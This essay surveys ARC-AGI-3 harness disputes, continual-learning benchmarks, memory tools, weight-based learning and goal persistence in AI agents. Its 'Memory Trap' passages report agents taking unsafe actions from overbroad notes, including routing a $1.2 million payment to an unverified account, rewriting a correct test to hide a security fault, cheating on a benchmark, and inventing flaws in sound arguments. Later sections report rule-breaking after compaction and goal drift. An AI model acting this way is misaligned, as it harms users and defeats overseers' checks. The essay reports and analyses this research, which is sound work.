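ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten members of the public who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person could finish them all. The figures for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. OpenAI estimates from recordings of the testers that the average tester would score 48% on the public set, compared with 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning kept.

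A score of 100% therefore means matching the median successful player on each level. This standard is demanding but below the best human play. Until April 2026, the baseline was the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize lowered it because one lucky early choice could set a pace that nobody else could match.

The ARC Prize Foundation gave people and models the same information. People got the same prompt as the models, saw each game once and had one attempt at it, with no hint that the session was related to AI. They couldn't run code or use a scratch pad, so the foundation attributes PRO-LONG's results to the model and its tools together.

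But people and models differed in what they could retain between moves. A person who works out on the fifth move that a key rotates the bucket still knows it on the sixth, whereas a model in the standard harness retains it only if it wrote it down. The provider's harness is closer to the conditions for people because the model keeps its reasoning from one move to the next, although people also forget and have no exact history to consult.

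Researchers could put people under the restriction of the standard harness by running a game as a relay. Each player would see the recent boards and the notes so far, make one move, add to the notes and hand over to a stranger. If teams of intelligent people did badly, a low score in the standard harness would be weak evidence about whether a model can learn a game. If they did well, a model's failure would look more like a weakness in taking notes. ARC Prize's human study had no such condition. Testing it would be fairly cheap compared with the $26,000 that one run of Astra cost.

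### Knowledge that the designers put in

ARC Prize distrusts special harnesses mainly because they may contain the intelligence of the people who built them. As an extreme case, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, and nobody would credit the model for that score. Milder cases are harder to judge, such as a harness whose designers have seen many of these games and tell the model how to approach them.

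To test this, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three of the public games, and then tried the harnesses on the others. With an early harness from the Duke University group behind PRO-LONG, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* report concludes that the format of the boards did not hold the model back, since it could succeed at TR87, and that results from such harnesses do not carry over to new games, since the gain did not extend to BP35.

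The first conclusion seems right for TR87, although *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, governs scores on the benchmark. The second is too strong. TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness carried over to at least one new game. BP35 is also among the hardest games for people, who solved it in 2 of 14 attempts. Fable 5 later scored 97.4% on the public set in PRO-LONG, taking the better of two runs for some games. Each of the 25 games is worth 4 points, so it must have made some progress on BP35. The earlier zero looks more like a limit of Opus 4.6 than a sign that the harness worked only on games its designers knew.

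Another test is to remove the designers' advice and see how much of the gain remains. With GPT-5.5, PRO-LONG came within 4 points of WorldModeler, although its prompt is about 30 lines long and WorldModeler's is 600. ARC Prize reports a similar result from Tufa Labs, which won a competition round in June 2026. The team found that hand-made tools made its model worse, and it credited its gains to better models and to letting the model see images of the board. The third-placed entrant in that round had its best run with all of its extra machinery turned off.

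So most of what a good harness contributes to these games seems to be a searchable record of what happened, rather than knowledge of the games. It is unclear whether this is also true of Schema, whose designers decided that the model should test theories as a physicist would. That advice is useful for almost any unfamiliar system, but people who take the test get no advice.

### Was the standard test fair?

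OpenAI objected that ARC Prize had tested its model in a condition that nobody uses. OpenAI's models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex both keep that reasoning. On this reading, the 7.8% result mostly reflected the test settings. A narrower dispute was over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older kind of interface, without features that Anthropic's interface already had. If it did, the comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 was also unfair.

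ARC Prize replies that models can only be compared like for like if every company uses the same minimal harness. This harness gives the model all the information the game requires and lets it decide what to keep. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to manage under those conditions. Chollet nevertheless gave OpenAI part of what it wanted. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepts general settings if they are open to all customers and weren't developed for the benchmark, but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of its format. He concedes that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thinks this is acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

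OpenAI is right that deleting Astra's thoughts after every move makes little sense if one wants to know whether it can learn an unfamiliar game. But the standard harness also measures a real skill, which is choosing what to write down for a successor that will know nothing else. The shop's assistant needs this skill whenever a case outlasts a session, and it can't always rely on retained reasoning instead, because that may not survive a change of model. Outsiders also can't read retained reasoning, so ARC Prize could study Astra's notes in the standard harness but not the hidden state behind its 99.9% score.

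The least defensible practice is to quote a score without its conditions. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". News outlets, including TNW by its own admission, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares Opus 5's result on the public games in Strands' own harness with the model's official 30.2% on the semi-private games, so both the harness and the games differ. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming a harness, and a reader could easily take this for an improvement on the model's 81.2%.

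### What such short games leave open

The median successful human attempt at one of these games took about eight minutes. That is long enough to show whether a system can form a theory, test it and use it a few levels later, but much too short to show how the same system would perform when handling a complaint over three weeks.

The games are also deterministic. An action always has the same effect in the same state, so a correct note never goes out of date. The shop's assistant would have to notice when a courier changed its terms and an old note became wrong, and even a perfect score is no evidence that a system can do that. Each game also starts with nothing carried over from earlier ones, so the scores don't show whether playing a hundred games makes a system better at the next.

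ARC-AGI-3 is only a limited test of how a model handles goals. The model has to discover what counts as winning, which is more than most tests require, and Opus 4.7 sometimes went wrong by following signs of progress that it had imagined. But the prompt includes the aim of winning at every turn, finishing a level confirms that the model is on the right track, and nobody interrupts with a different request. A model could do very well here and still lose track of the customer's wishes in the second week. A coloured grid and seven kinds of action also hardly test whether thinking needs a body.

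The limited evidence from ARC-AGI-3 favours the view that models can learn from notes without changing their weights. Systems with fixed weights have learned dozens of unfamiliar games from what was in their context windows and files, and GPT-6.2 Astra has now learned all 55 of the semi-private ones. But a person can master one of these games in eight minutes, and the argument about imitation concerned learning that takes a person years and millions of small changes to the brain. Patel's complaint was similarly about what a video editor learns over six months, and a model could score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 without being able to learn that.

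## Learning that lasts from one task to the next

The shop's assistant deals repeatedly with the same couriers, suppliers and refund rules, so what it learns from a complaint in March should make it better at its job in June. ARC-AGI-3 does not test this kind of continual learning, but other experiments do, mostly with systems that store what they learn as text.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets three requirements for continual learning beyond good retrieval. The improvement must survive delay and interference from other material, the system must be able to revise what it learned when the world changes, and the benefit must extend beyond the episodes it remembers. Recall alone is not enough, because an assistant could quote every old case word for word and still handle the next one no better than before.

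### Measuring what experience adds

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) presents a test along these lines. Each of its six tasks is a long series of related problems with a hidden structure that no model could know from its training. Questions strung together from existing benchmarks would not have worked, because a strong model would do well on those from the start without learning anything. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience ought to help.

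| Task | Length | What a system can learn | What changes on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | More transmitters become active in later stages |
| Software repair | 19 issues | Where the code and its tests are | A second project replaces the first |
| Disease survival | 20 studies | Which traits predict survival | Five sources use different names and biased samples |
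| Database questions | 40 questions | What the cryptic tables and columns mean | A migration after question 20 |
| Poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed strategy | The opponent changes four times |
| Furniture sales | 12 years | Growth rates and the effect of prices | The visible store rotates, and new irrelevant columns appear |

In the database task, a system answers questions about product reviews without being given a description of the database. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, and a column called "vrf" marks verified purchases. The system can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer earns more when the system uses fewer queries. A system that remembers the column names can often answer with a single query. Halfway through, a migration adds a new price column but leaves the outdated one in place, so a system that keeps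 relying on its old notes gets wrong answers.

To separate learning from ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system with its accumulated experience and again with a reset before every problem. The *gain* is the difference between the two scores. They then divide it by the most that the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score when reset) ÷ (maximum score − score when reset)

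Suppose a system scores an average of 0.55 with experience and 0.40 when reset, out of a maximum of 1.0. Its normalised gain is (0.55 − 0.40) ÷ (1.0 − 0.40) = 0.25, so it has made a quarter of the possible improvement.

That quarter is probably more impressive than it sounds. To get the maximum on the database task, a system would have to answer all 40 questions correctly without any exploratory queries, which nobody could do with an unfamiliar database. Even a perfect learner would therefore have a gain below 1. We don't know how well people would do, but Snorkel AI, the company that publishes the leaderboard, is helping to collect human results for some of the tasks.

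### Memory tools against a plain transcript

The systems keep their experience in several ways. Plain in-context learning leaves the whole history in the context window. With the notepad, the model writes notes that the harness adds to each later prompt. Mem0 extracts short memories from each step and retrieves the ten most relevant ones. ACE maintains a playbook and updates it after every problem. Claude Code and Codex continue one long conversation and compact it when necessary.

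The figures below come from Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard. The reward column measures performance with experience, on a scale where 0 is the score of GPT-5.4 with a plain transcript and a reset before every problem. The cost is for one run through all six tasks.

| Memory | Model | Gain | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.241 | 0.196 | $30 |
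| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.241 | 0.185 | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 0.224 | 0.148 | $18 |
| Plain history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.195 | 0.183 | $50 |
| Plain history | GPT-5.4 | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.182 | 0.132 | $32 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 0.156 | 0.104 | $14 |
| Plain history | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.155 | 0.092 | $8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 0.120 | 0.057 | $27 |
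| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.081 | 0.003 | $13 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 0.077 | 0.066 | $63 |
| Plain history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.036 | −0.076 | $15 |

The paper's figures differ from these, in a few cases by 8 to 10 percentage points. Neither source has results for Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra models. The newest model in the table, Opus 4.7, dates from April 2026, so the table doesn't cover current systems.

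Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for reward, but less clearly for gain. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had a lower reward than the plain history but a larger gain (0.224 against 0.189). The two measures can disagree because each system's gain is measured from its own score when reset. On the software task, the paper reports that GPT-5.4 with Mem0 scored 11.1 with experience and 8.1 when reset, while the plain version scored 10.1 and 9.5. Mem0's gain was 2.3 points larger, but 1.3 of those points came from its lower score when reset.

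Mem0 may handicap the model within a single issue, or the worse start may be chance, since Asawa and colleagues measured each reset baseline only once per task. The two overall gains they report are almost identical, at 20.2% and 20.1%, with margins of error of 5.9 and 9.1 points. The safer conclusion is that GPT-5.4 learned about equally well with Mem0 and with a plain transcript.

The gain depended on both the memory and the model. With GPT-5.4, it ranged from 0.077 to 0.224 across memories, and with the plain history, it ranged from 0.036 to 0.241 across models. The effect of the memory may also depend on the model. The notepad did worse than the full history with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but better with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the margins of error are too wide to be sure of this.

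Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad was the best of all the systems at forecasting furniture sales, but at poker it did much worse with the same kind of notes than without them. It won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over 120 hands when reset before every hand and 340 with the full history, but only 115 with its notes. Perhaps notes about one opponent misled it against the next, while the growth rates behind the furniture sales never changed. The notepad alone can't explain the poker result, because GPT-5.4 played about equally well with and without its notes.

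A complete transcript has the same advantage here as the full log had in PRO-LONG. But Asawa and colleagues' longest series has only 120 problems. If an assistant handled complaints for a year, its transcript would outgrow any current context window, and it would have to rely on summaries or retrieval, which the memory systems had trouble with.

### Storing, retrieving and using

When experience from one task doesn't help with the next, engineers need to know which step failed. Storage failed if the record is missing or misleading. Retrieval failed if the record is sound but never reached the prompt. If the record reached the prompt and the model ignored or misapplied it, the failure was in using it.

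The clearest evidence about retrieval comes from *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026). In this study, an agent repaired code over 12 rounds in which some types of task recurred. It wrote down skills as it worked, and the ones it kept were chosen using tests. When the agent used the same memory for every task, an instruction that helped with one type of repair could hurt another. When the harness retrieved only the skills for the current type, average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816. Both setups had the same proposed skills and the same decisions about which to keep, so the improvement came from retrieval.

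In a wider test on 27 series of tasks with the model Qwen3-Coder-Next, the sorted memory beat the shared one by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055. The shared memory therefore did slightly worse on average than the agent that never updated, although it could draw on real experience.

Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, explain why storing text does not avoid the *stability-plasticity dilemma*, the trade-off between learning new things easily and keeping what was learned before. Adding a note to a file erases nothing, but the context window has limited room, and old and new experiences compete for it at retrieval. If the shop's search favours recent cases, the assistant can miss a lesson from March that is still on file.

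Poor retrieval can't explain some of the failures that Asawa and colleagues describe. In the survival task, one system reached its fifteenth study with relevant notes from earlier studies in its notepad but used them badly. It decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups belonged to "a different study schema" and submitted the same three survival estimates for all of them. It scored 0.005, when the best possible average is 0.162.

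Another system put too much weight on the latest feedback. When forecasting sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, it concluded after one round that its forecasts had been too high and predicted 228 sales for 2039. A round later, it concluded that they had been too low and predicted 499. A person with years of sales figures would be unlikely to double a long-term forecast because of one more year's data. This looks like a weakness in the model's judgement, which more storage wouldn't fix.

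### Notes that say too much

Suppose a customer waiting for a replacement hose writes, "Just send it, no need to check with me." The assistant might save a note that customers don't want to confirm deliveries. The next customer, who asked to confirm the date, then has a washing machine delivered when nobody is home.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of error. In one experiment, agents carried out 20 minor programming chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note for later sessions. The researchers then gave it simulated high-stakes tasks where it should have consulted the user or run a check before acting. They loaded the notes automatically, so a failure to retrieve them could not explain any errors.

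Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in fewer than 1% of these episodes. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. In one example, the agent routed a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The notes came only from programming chores, but they were about as harmful in everyday tasks.

Liang and colleagues gave other agents the raw transcript of the same chore to find out whether the fault lay in writing the note or in using it. A transcript shows exactly what the user was talking about, so any mistake an agent makes with one must come from how it uses the information. Agents with transcripts acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of episodes, usually less often than agents with notes, so both steps contributed. A model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instruction behind them, which is a fault in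 how they were written. But when Sonnet 4.6 had to apply a batch of already reviewed decisions, it acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either a note or a transcript.

In another experiment, agents repaired software tests that had gone out of date while the code was correct. They learned to update a test when it conflicted with the code. Later they faced the reverse: the code had a security fault, and a correct test had caught it. In 82% of episodes with its notes, Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 1% with transcripts and 3% with no memory. Most of the problem here seems to come from turning the experience into a note.

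A rule for writing narrower notes might help with this, but the judged breadth of a note did not consistently predict how often an agent acted unsafely. A short note may also influence a model more than a long transcript simply because it is short and reads like an order.

Stronger models were not reliably safer. On a benchmark where agents can pass only by cheating, notes from the test repairs raised the cheating rate of Opus 4.8 from 29% to 74%, a larger increase than for the older models. The rate for Claude Fable 5 rose only from 18% to 19%. But in a different experiment, when Fable 5 had notes about users who had suffered from overly lenient feedback, it found non-existent flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without the notes. Liang and colleagues built their scenarios to bring out such errors, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often they happen in ordinary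 use.

If the problem is how a model writes and reads notes, one remedy is to train it to do this better. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) does so with reinforcement learning and ordinary files. In one of its practice environments, the model makes a series of related purchases over six sessions. The environment clears the transcript between sessions, so the model has to record what the customer wants in order to use that information later. This kind of training changes the model's weights to teach it how to keep notes, while the experience itself stays in the files.

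### When a memory is only a burden

Some memory tools hurt performance even when the notes are good. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks in a ReAct loop, then added a scratchpad to the same loop. The model could write notes in it, and the harness repeated them in every prompt. On tasks that take people more than half an hour, the scratchpad helped none of the models. Khanal and colleagues classify six as hurt and four as unaffected. Kimi K2.5 lost the most, with its score for partly completed work falling from 0.85 to 0.71. The count of six is not firm, because three models lost 0.03 each and the researchers classified two of them as hurt and one as unaffected.

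This is weak evidence about lasting learning because the scratchpad started empty with each task and could carry nothing over. It also largely duplicated the conversation history, which the model could already see. Khanal and colleagues blame the overhead, since writing notes takes steps and a growing scratchpad takes up space. Their harness also stopped a run after 120,000 input tokens, and repeating the notes on every turn would have used up that allowance sooner. The problem may therefore have been the overhead of storing, retrieving and using unneeded notes, rather than a failure at any of those steps.

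Memory is much more useful when later sessions depend on earlier ones. *SCLATE* (2026) reports a test of ten models over 346 rounds in which every form of memory scored higher than the same harness without memory, for every model. But in 11 of 50 comparisons, adding a separate memory system gave a lower score than the harness's built-in notes. Eight of those cases came from one harness, Hermes, whose own notes and skills were already good.

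How much memory helps an agent also depends on the order and similarity of its tasks. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares series built so that later tasks reuse parts of earlier solutions with series where such reuse isn't guaranteed. The series with planned reuse separated good memory designs from bad ones more clearly. On the other series, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent worse. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the memory designs, which suggests a problem with storing and retrieving, but part of the explanation is that some series contain little worth learning. *AdMem* (2026) similarly finds that the benefit depends on how much knowledge the tasks share. A disappointing result on unrelated tasks should not count against stored text, because a person would not improve much on them either.

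### Faster starts, similar finishes

The most recent of these experiments tests whether AI agents get better at research. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind a set of data. The agents had 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments and choose their best solution. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from problem to problem, and another started fresh each time.

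The researchers scored solutions on data the agents never saw. They reported the score of the final solution and the score of the best solution so far, averaged over the 30 minutes. The average is higher when an agent finds a good solution early. The table shows how each measure changed with experience, in points out of 100.

| Model | Averaged over the 30 minutes | Final solution |
|---|---|---|
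| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

With experience, all five agents found good solutions sooner, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better ones. The experienced copies led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Most of the advantage came at the start. Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier with experience, and four of the five agents also began with a better one. When Qin and colleagues measured only the improvement after the first valid solution, the experienced copies did slightly worse. This measure puts them at a disadvantage, because an agent that starts with a better solution has less left to improve.

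One explanation is that the problems were too easy to leave much room for improvement. Without any experience, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 80, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 70. The experience was also short, at most four earlier problems of half an hour each. On the artificial problems, where the researchers knew exactly what the tasks had in common, the advantage from experience tended to grow over a series. So the results do not show that learning from text stops early. They also come mostly from single pairs of runs.

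A smaller experiment is more useful for working out where the fault lies. Every agent started each problem in a fresh session and could inherit only a set of cards, on which an agent had recorded claims, evidence and advice from earlier problems. Some agents got cards from related problems, some got cards from an unrelated series, and some got none. Agents that got cards received the whole set, so they didn't need to retrieve anything.

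Relevant cards gave Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol better first solutions than unrelated cards did, by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but slowed their progress overall. The reverse was true for Sonnet 4.6. The relevance of the cards made little difference to the final results, except with GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse with relevant cards. Compared with having no cards, unrelated cards helped Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 about as much as relevant ones did. Perhaps any set of cards reminds an agent to work carefully. If so, some of the apparent learning in other studies may be a similar effect. Few of those studies gave their agents irrelevant notes as a control.

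Qin and colleagues conclude that keeping experience and using it well are separate abilities. Their records of individual runs support this. One agent applied an old lesson too strongly, and others replaced a reliable solution with one that only looked better on the practice data. But some problems came from how experience was stored. Very specific cards kept Sonnet 4.6 using a poor type of forecasting model, and more carefully written cards might have included when the advice applied.

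A more fundamental objection is that better cards would not be enough. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo* argues that files and searchable databases only provide lookup, whereas the brain also has a slow process that turns episodes into general knowledge. It offers a proof that a system with only retrieval has a ceiling, because it cannot apply an abstract rule to a new combination that resembles nothing in its store. This is a serious problem for search that depends on resemblance, but less so for a general rule in a file that the harness loads into every call, since the model can apply the rule without finding a similar case. For example, after three rejected claims, the assistant can write "this courier rejects claims without a photograph of the packaging", which is already a small generalisation. Skills that nobody can write down are harder to handle this way.

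### Learning in the weights

The other way to retain experience is to keep training the model. The shop could collect a year of complaints and replies, mark which replies went well, and adjust the model's weights to make good replies more likely. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting.

It happens because the same weights serve many purposes. Training moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the error on the new examples. If L(new) is that error, L(old) is the error on everything the model could already do, and η is the size of the step, then one step changes the old error by roughly

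change in L(old) ≈ −η × [gradient of L(old) · gradient of L(new)]

A gradient is the direction in which an error rises fastest, and the dot stands for a product that is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they conflict. Learning about couriers also improves the old abilities if the directions agree, but raises the old error if they conflict. The training does not correct for this because it does not use the old examples. After thousands of steps, an assistant could be excellent at courier claims but worse at arithmetic than before.

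One remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples with the new ones so that errors on the old examples also affect the update. It requires keeping suitable examples and makes each update take more compute. Another remedy is to change as few weights as possible. *Sparse memory finetuning* does this in a model with a large bank of memory slots, where each piece of text activates only a few slots. Training updates only the slots that the new material activates heavily and other material rarely activates. Most of the model stays unchanged, so the new training can damage less of what it learned before.

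Google researchers have tried building the updates into the model itself. Their design Titans, from the end of 2024, contains a small memory network that changes its own weights as it reads. When the memory network predicts a passage badly, it takes a small training step to store it. To recall something, the model passes a query through the network. Ordinary training beforehand teaches the model how strongly to store things and how fast to forget them. The largest version had 760 million weights, far fewer than the roughly one trillion in Kimi K2.5.

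A later design, Hope, has parts that update at different speeds. Fast parts take in what the model has just read, while slow parts change less often and so protect older knowledge. The researchers converted a Llama 3 model to a version of this design and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. It then had to learn to translate Manchu and afterwards Kalamang, two languages with very little written material. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost its Manchu when it moved on to Kalamang. With parts updating at three speeds, it did nearly as well as a model that had to learn only one of the languages. This is evidence that changing weights can preserve something that a context window loses, but learning two languages in a row is a much smaller test than a year of work.

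In October 2026 Google Research's *The sleep framework* proposed a separate sleep phase in which a model adds new facts to its lasting knowledge. The phase is also meant to strengthen reasoning and limit catastrophic forgetting. For the shop, a separate phase would have a practical advantage over constant updating, because engineers could train the assistant overnight, test it in the morning and go back to the previous version if it had got worse.

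These results don't show that training a model's weights on an experience works better than giving the model notes on it. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes weights, and Qin and colleagues kept the weights fixed. An obvious next step would be to train an adapter on the transcripts from the database or furniture task, then compare the adapted model with the original model reading the same transcripts. The poor results of some memory tools are evidence against those tools, but we can't treat them as evidence for changing the weights until someone runs this comparison with a strong model.

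### The overhang argument

Some people think that weight-based learning could arrive suddenly and have large effects. They say there is a *continual learning overhang*, meaning abilities that models already have but can't use until they also have a pathway from the context window to the weights. If methods like Titans and Hope work in full-size models and no other obstacle turns up, systems might improve very quickly once developers adopt these methods. Much safety research would also need revising, because it assumes that a model's weights stay the same after testing.

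Both conditions are substantial. Designs that work with 760 million weights do not always work with a thousand times as many. Giving each customer separate weights would also cost more, because providers save money by running many customers' requests through the same weights at once. The right training data may also be scarce. Books and web pages rarely show someone failing at a task, getting feedback and gradually improving, so a model that could update its own weights might not have learned what to store in them.

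The experiments with notes add another reason for doubt, because if models write overbroad notes from harmless conversations, they may also choose overbroad lessons to train on. An engineer can delete a bad sentence from a file, but finding a bad lesson among billions of weights is much harder, and removing it may disturb something else.

The overhang may also be smaller than the argument assumes, because memory tools already use some of it. On Asawa and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.4 achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement with only a transcript. Changing the weights would add only the improvement that text can't provide, and nobody has measured how large that is.

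### A new model or a new part

Suppose that the shop does train its assistant overnight and the assistant improves. Whether this closed an intelligence gap or an integration gap depends on what counts as the same model. If f(w, p) is the answer that a model with weights w gives to a prompt p, there are three ways to add what the shop has learned:

- Notes n go into the prompt: f(w, p + n).
- An adapter Δ changes the weights: f(w + Δ, p).
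- A built-in memory m changes as the model reads: f(w, p, m).

Notes leave the model unchanged, but an adapter makes it a different model. If an adapter brought an improvement that notes could not match, that would point to an intelligence gap. The adapter also affects the response to every prompt, even those unrelated to the shop's experience.

Built-in memory is harder to classify. The numbers in m are technically weights, but they store information as a notebook would, and training fixed the rule for updating them. It seems better to treat m as part of the system's stored data, because it would be odd to say that the shop has a new model after every email. On this view, the developer made a new model once, by building one with such a memory. The gap would still have been in the old model, because no harness could have given it that kind of memory.

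Liang and colleagues found that reading the agents' notes was a poor guide to how the agents behaved. A company that changes a model's weights has to test it again for safety, and a shop whose assistant learns only from text also needs to keep testing it as the file grows, even though the shop can read the notes.

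## Keeping a goal and acting over long periods

Good notes on couriers won't help the customer if the assistant stops pursuing her washing machine in the second week. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that models lack persistent goals, but the phrase covers several different abilities. An agent has to retain its goal, stick to it despite tempting offers, angry emails or its own earlier mistakes, and start work even when nobody has written to it. A harness can supply part of each ability.

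| Ability | What a harness can supply | What is left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Retaining the aim | A goal repeated in every prompt, a task list | Seeing that the goal applies to the present decision |
| Sticking to it | Firmer wording, a checker, an edited history | Preferring the goal to other requests and to its own habits |
| Starting unprompted | A timer or trigger | Judging whether there is anything to do |

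Integration gaps belong in the middle column, and intelligence gaps are more likely to show up in the right-hand one.

### Retaining the aim

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a standing rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then some routine work, and then a request that would break the rule. With the full history in the prompt, none of the seven models broke a rule. After the harness compacted the history, they broke rules in 30% of episodes. When the harness kept the rule out of the compaction and put it back into the prompt, which took about 47 tokens, the rate returned to zero.

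Violations rose most, by 50 percentage points, for rules specific to one employer, such as a $100 spending limit. They rose by only 6 points for bans on actions that models often refuse to take anyway, such as deleting a production database. The customer's request to confirm the date is vulnerable in the same way as the spending limit, since nothing in a model's training would lead it to wait for her.

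Chen also had three models write summaries and had each of the same three act on every model's summaries. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule in 15 episodes for each combination of writer and agent.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Violations seem to depend on the model that writes the summary, as Chen concludes, because every agent did much better with GLM's summaries. But Chen goes too far in concluding that the acting model doesn't matter, since the violation rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted. Restoring the rule removed the problem for all seven models, so the failure was an integration gap.

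This result is clearer than the one Wang and colleagues got with their email agent. That agent sometimes broke a restated instruction, perhaps because its summary had also changed the task. Chen's agents faced one request that clearly broke one rule. Repeating a goal probably works best when nothing else in the prompt contradicts it.

An agent can also have a goal stored in its notes but fail to load it when it needs to act on it. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, make this argument about an agent's identity, which they take to include its role, goals and constraints. Suppose the shop's harness loads only the notes that resemble the latest message. When the supplier writes about stock, it loads "wants a replacement, not a refund". When the customer writes about dates, it loads "confirm the date first". Then the courier offers a slot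 on Thursday, and the search returns the courier's terms and the order number but not the note about confirming, so the assistant books Thursday without confirming the date. If an engineer later asked the assistant what the customer wanted, each question would retrieve the right note, and the assistant would answer correctly.

Perrier and Bennett distinguish two properties of a stretch of consecutive calls. The parts of a goal *occur* if each of them is in the prompt at some point in the stretch. They are *co-instantiated* if a single call has all of them. Write p for "the prompt contains the wish for a replacement", q for "the prompt contains the condition about dates", and ◇ for "at some point in the stretch". Then

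◇(p and q) implies ◇p and ◇q, but ◇p and ◇q does not imply ◇(p and q).

If the harness loads p on even-numbered calls and q on odd-numbered ones, any two consecutive calls contain both, but no single call does. The agent would score 100% on a measure of occurrence and 0% on one of co-instantiation. Tests that ask an agent to recall its instructions one at a time measure something close to occurrence, but acting safely requires co-instantiation.

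Perrier and Bennett prove that this can happen but don't measure how often it does. It is an integration gap by construction, because a harness that loads the whole goal at every call removes it. Loading the whole goal is easy with two conditions but harder with two hundred, when the goal competes with the work for space in the prompt. Even if every part is in the prompt, the model may not use them all.

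In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) removed a stored plan from an agent that played ARC-AGI-3 games. Ordinary code had kept the plan and presented it to the model. The agent's rate of abandoning its goal was 0.00 with the plan and 1.00 without it. However, the measure counts departures from the plan that the full system would have made, and the agent without the store never saw that plan, so it was unlikely to follow it. The result also rests on one game and on only two scored runs without the store. More importantly, no version of the agent completed a single level in 52 runs, even when it kept to its plan.

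### Sticking to the aim

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents hold on to a goal that stays in the prompt. They made a model the portfolio manager of an invented investment firm. Its goal, set in the system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the context window), was either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock suited one goal or the other. The agent then received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal but never instructed it to switch. For instance, a pension trustee might complain that the fund's environmental policy was costing pensioners money.

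The researchers measured *goal drift* by comparing the agent with an undisturbed copy:

drift = share of budget the undisturbed agent put into stocks that suit the goal − share the pressured agent put into them

If the first share is 80% and the second 60%, drift is 0.2. Negative values count as zero. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across four models if the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Drift fell significantly for every model when a few added sentences told the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other.

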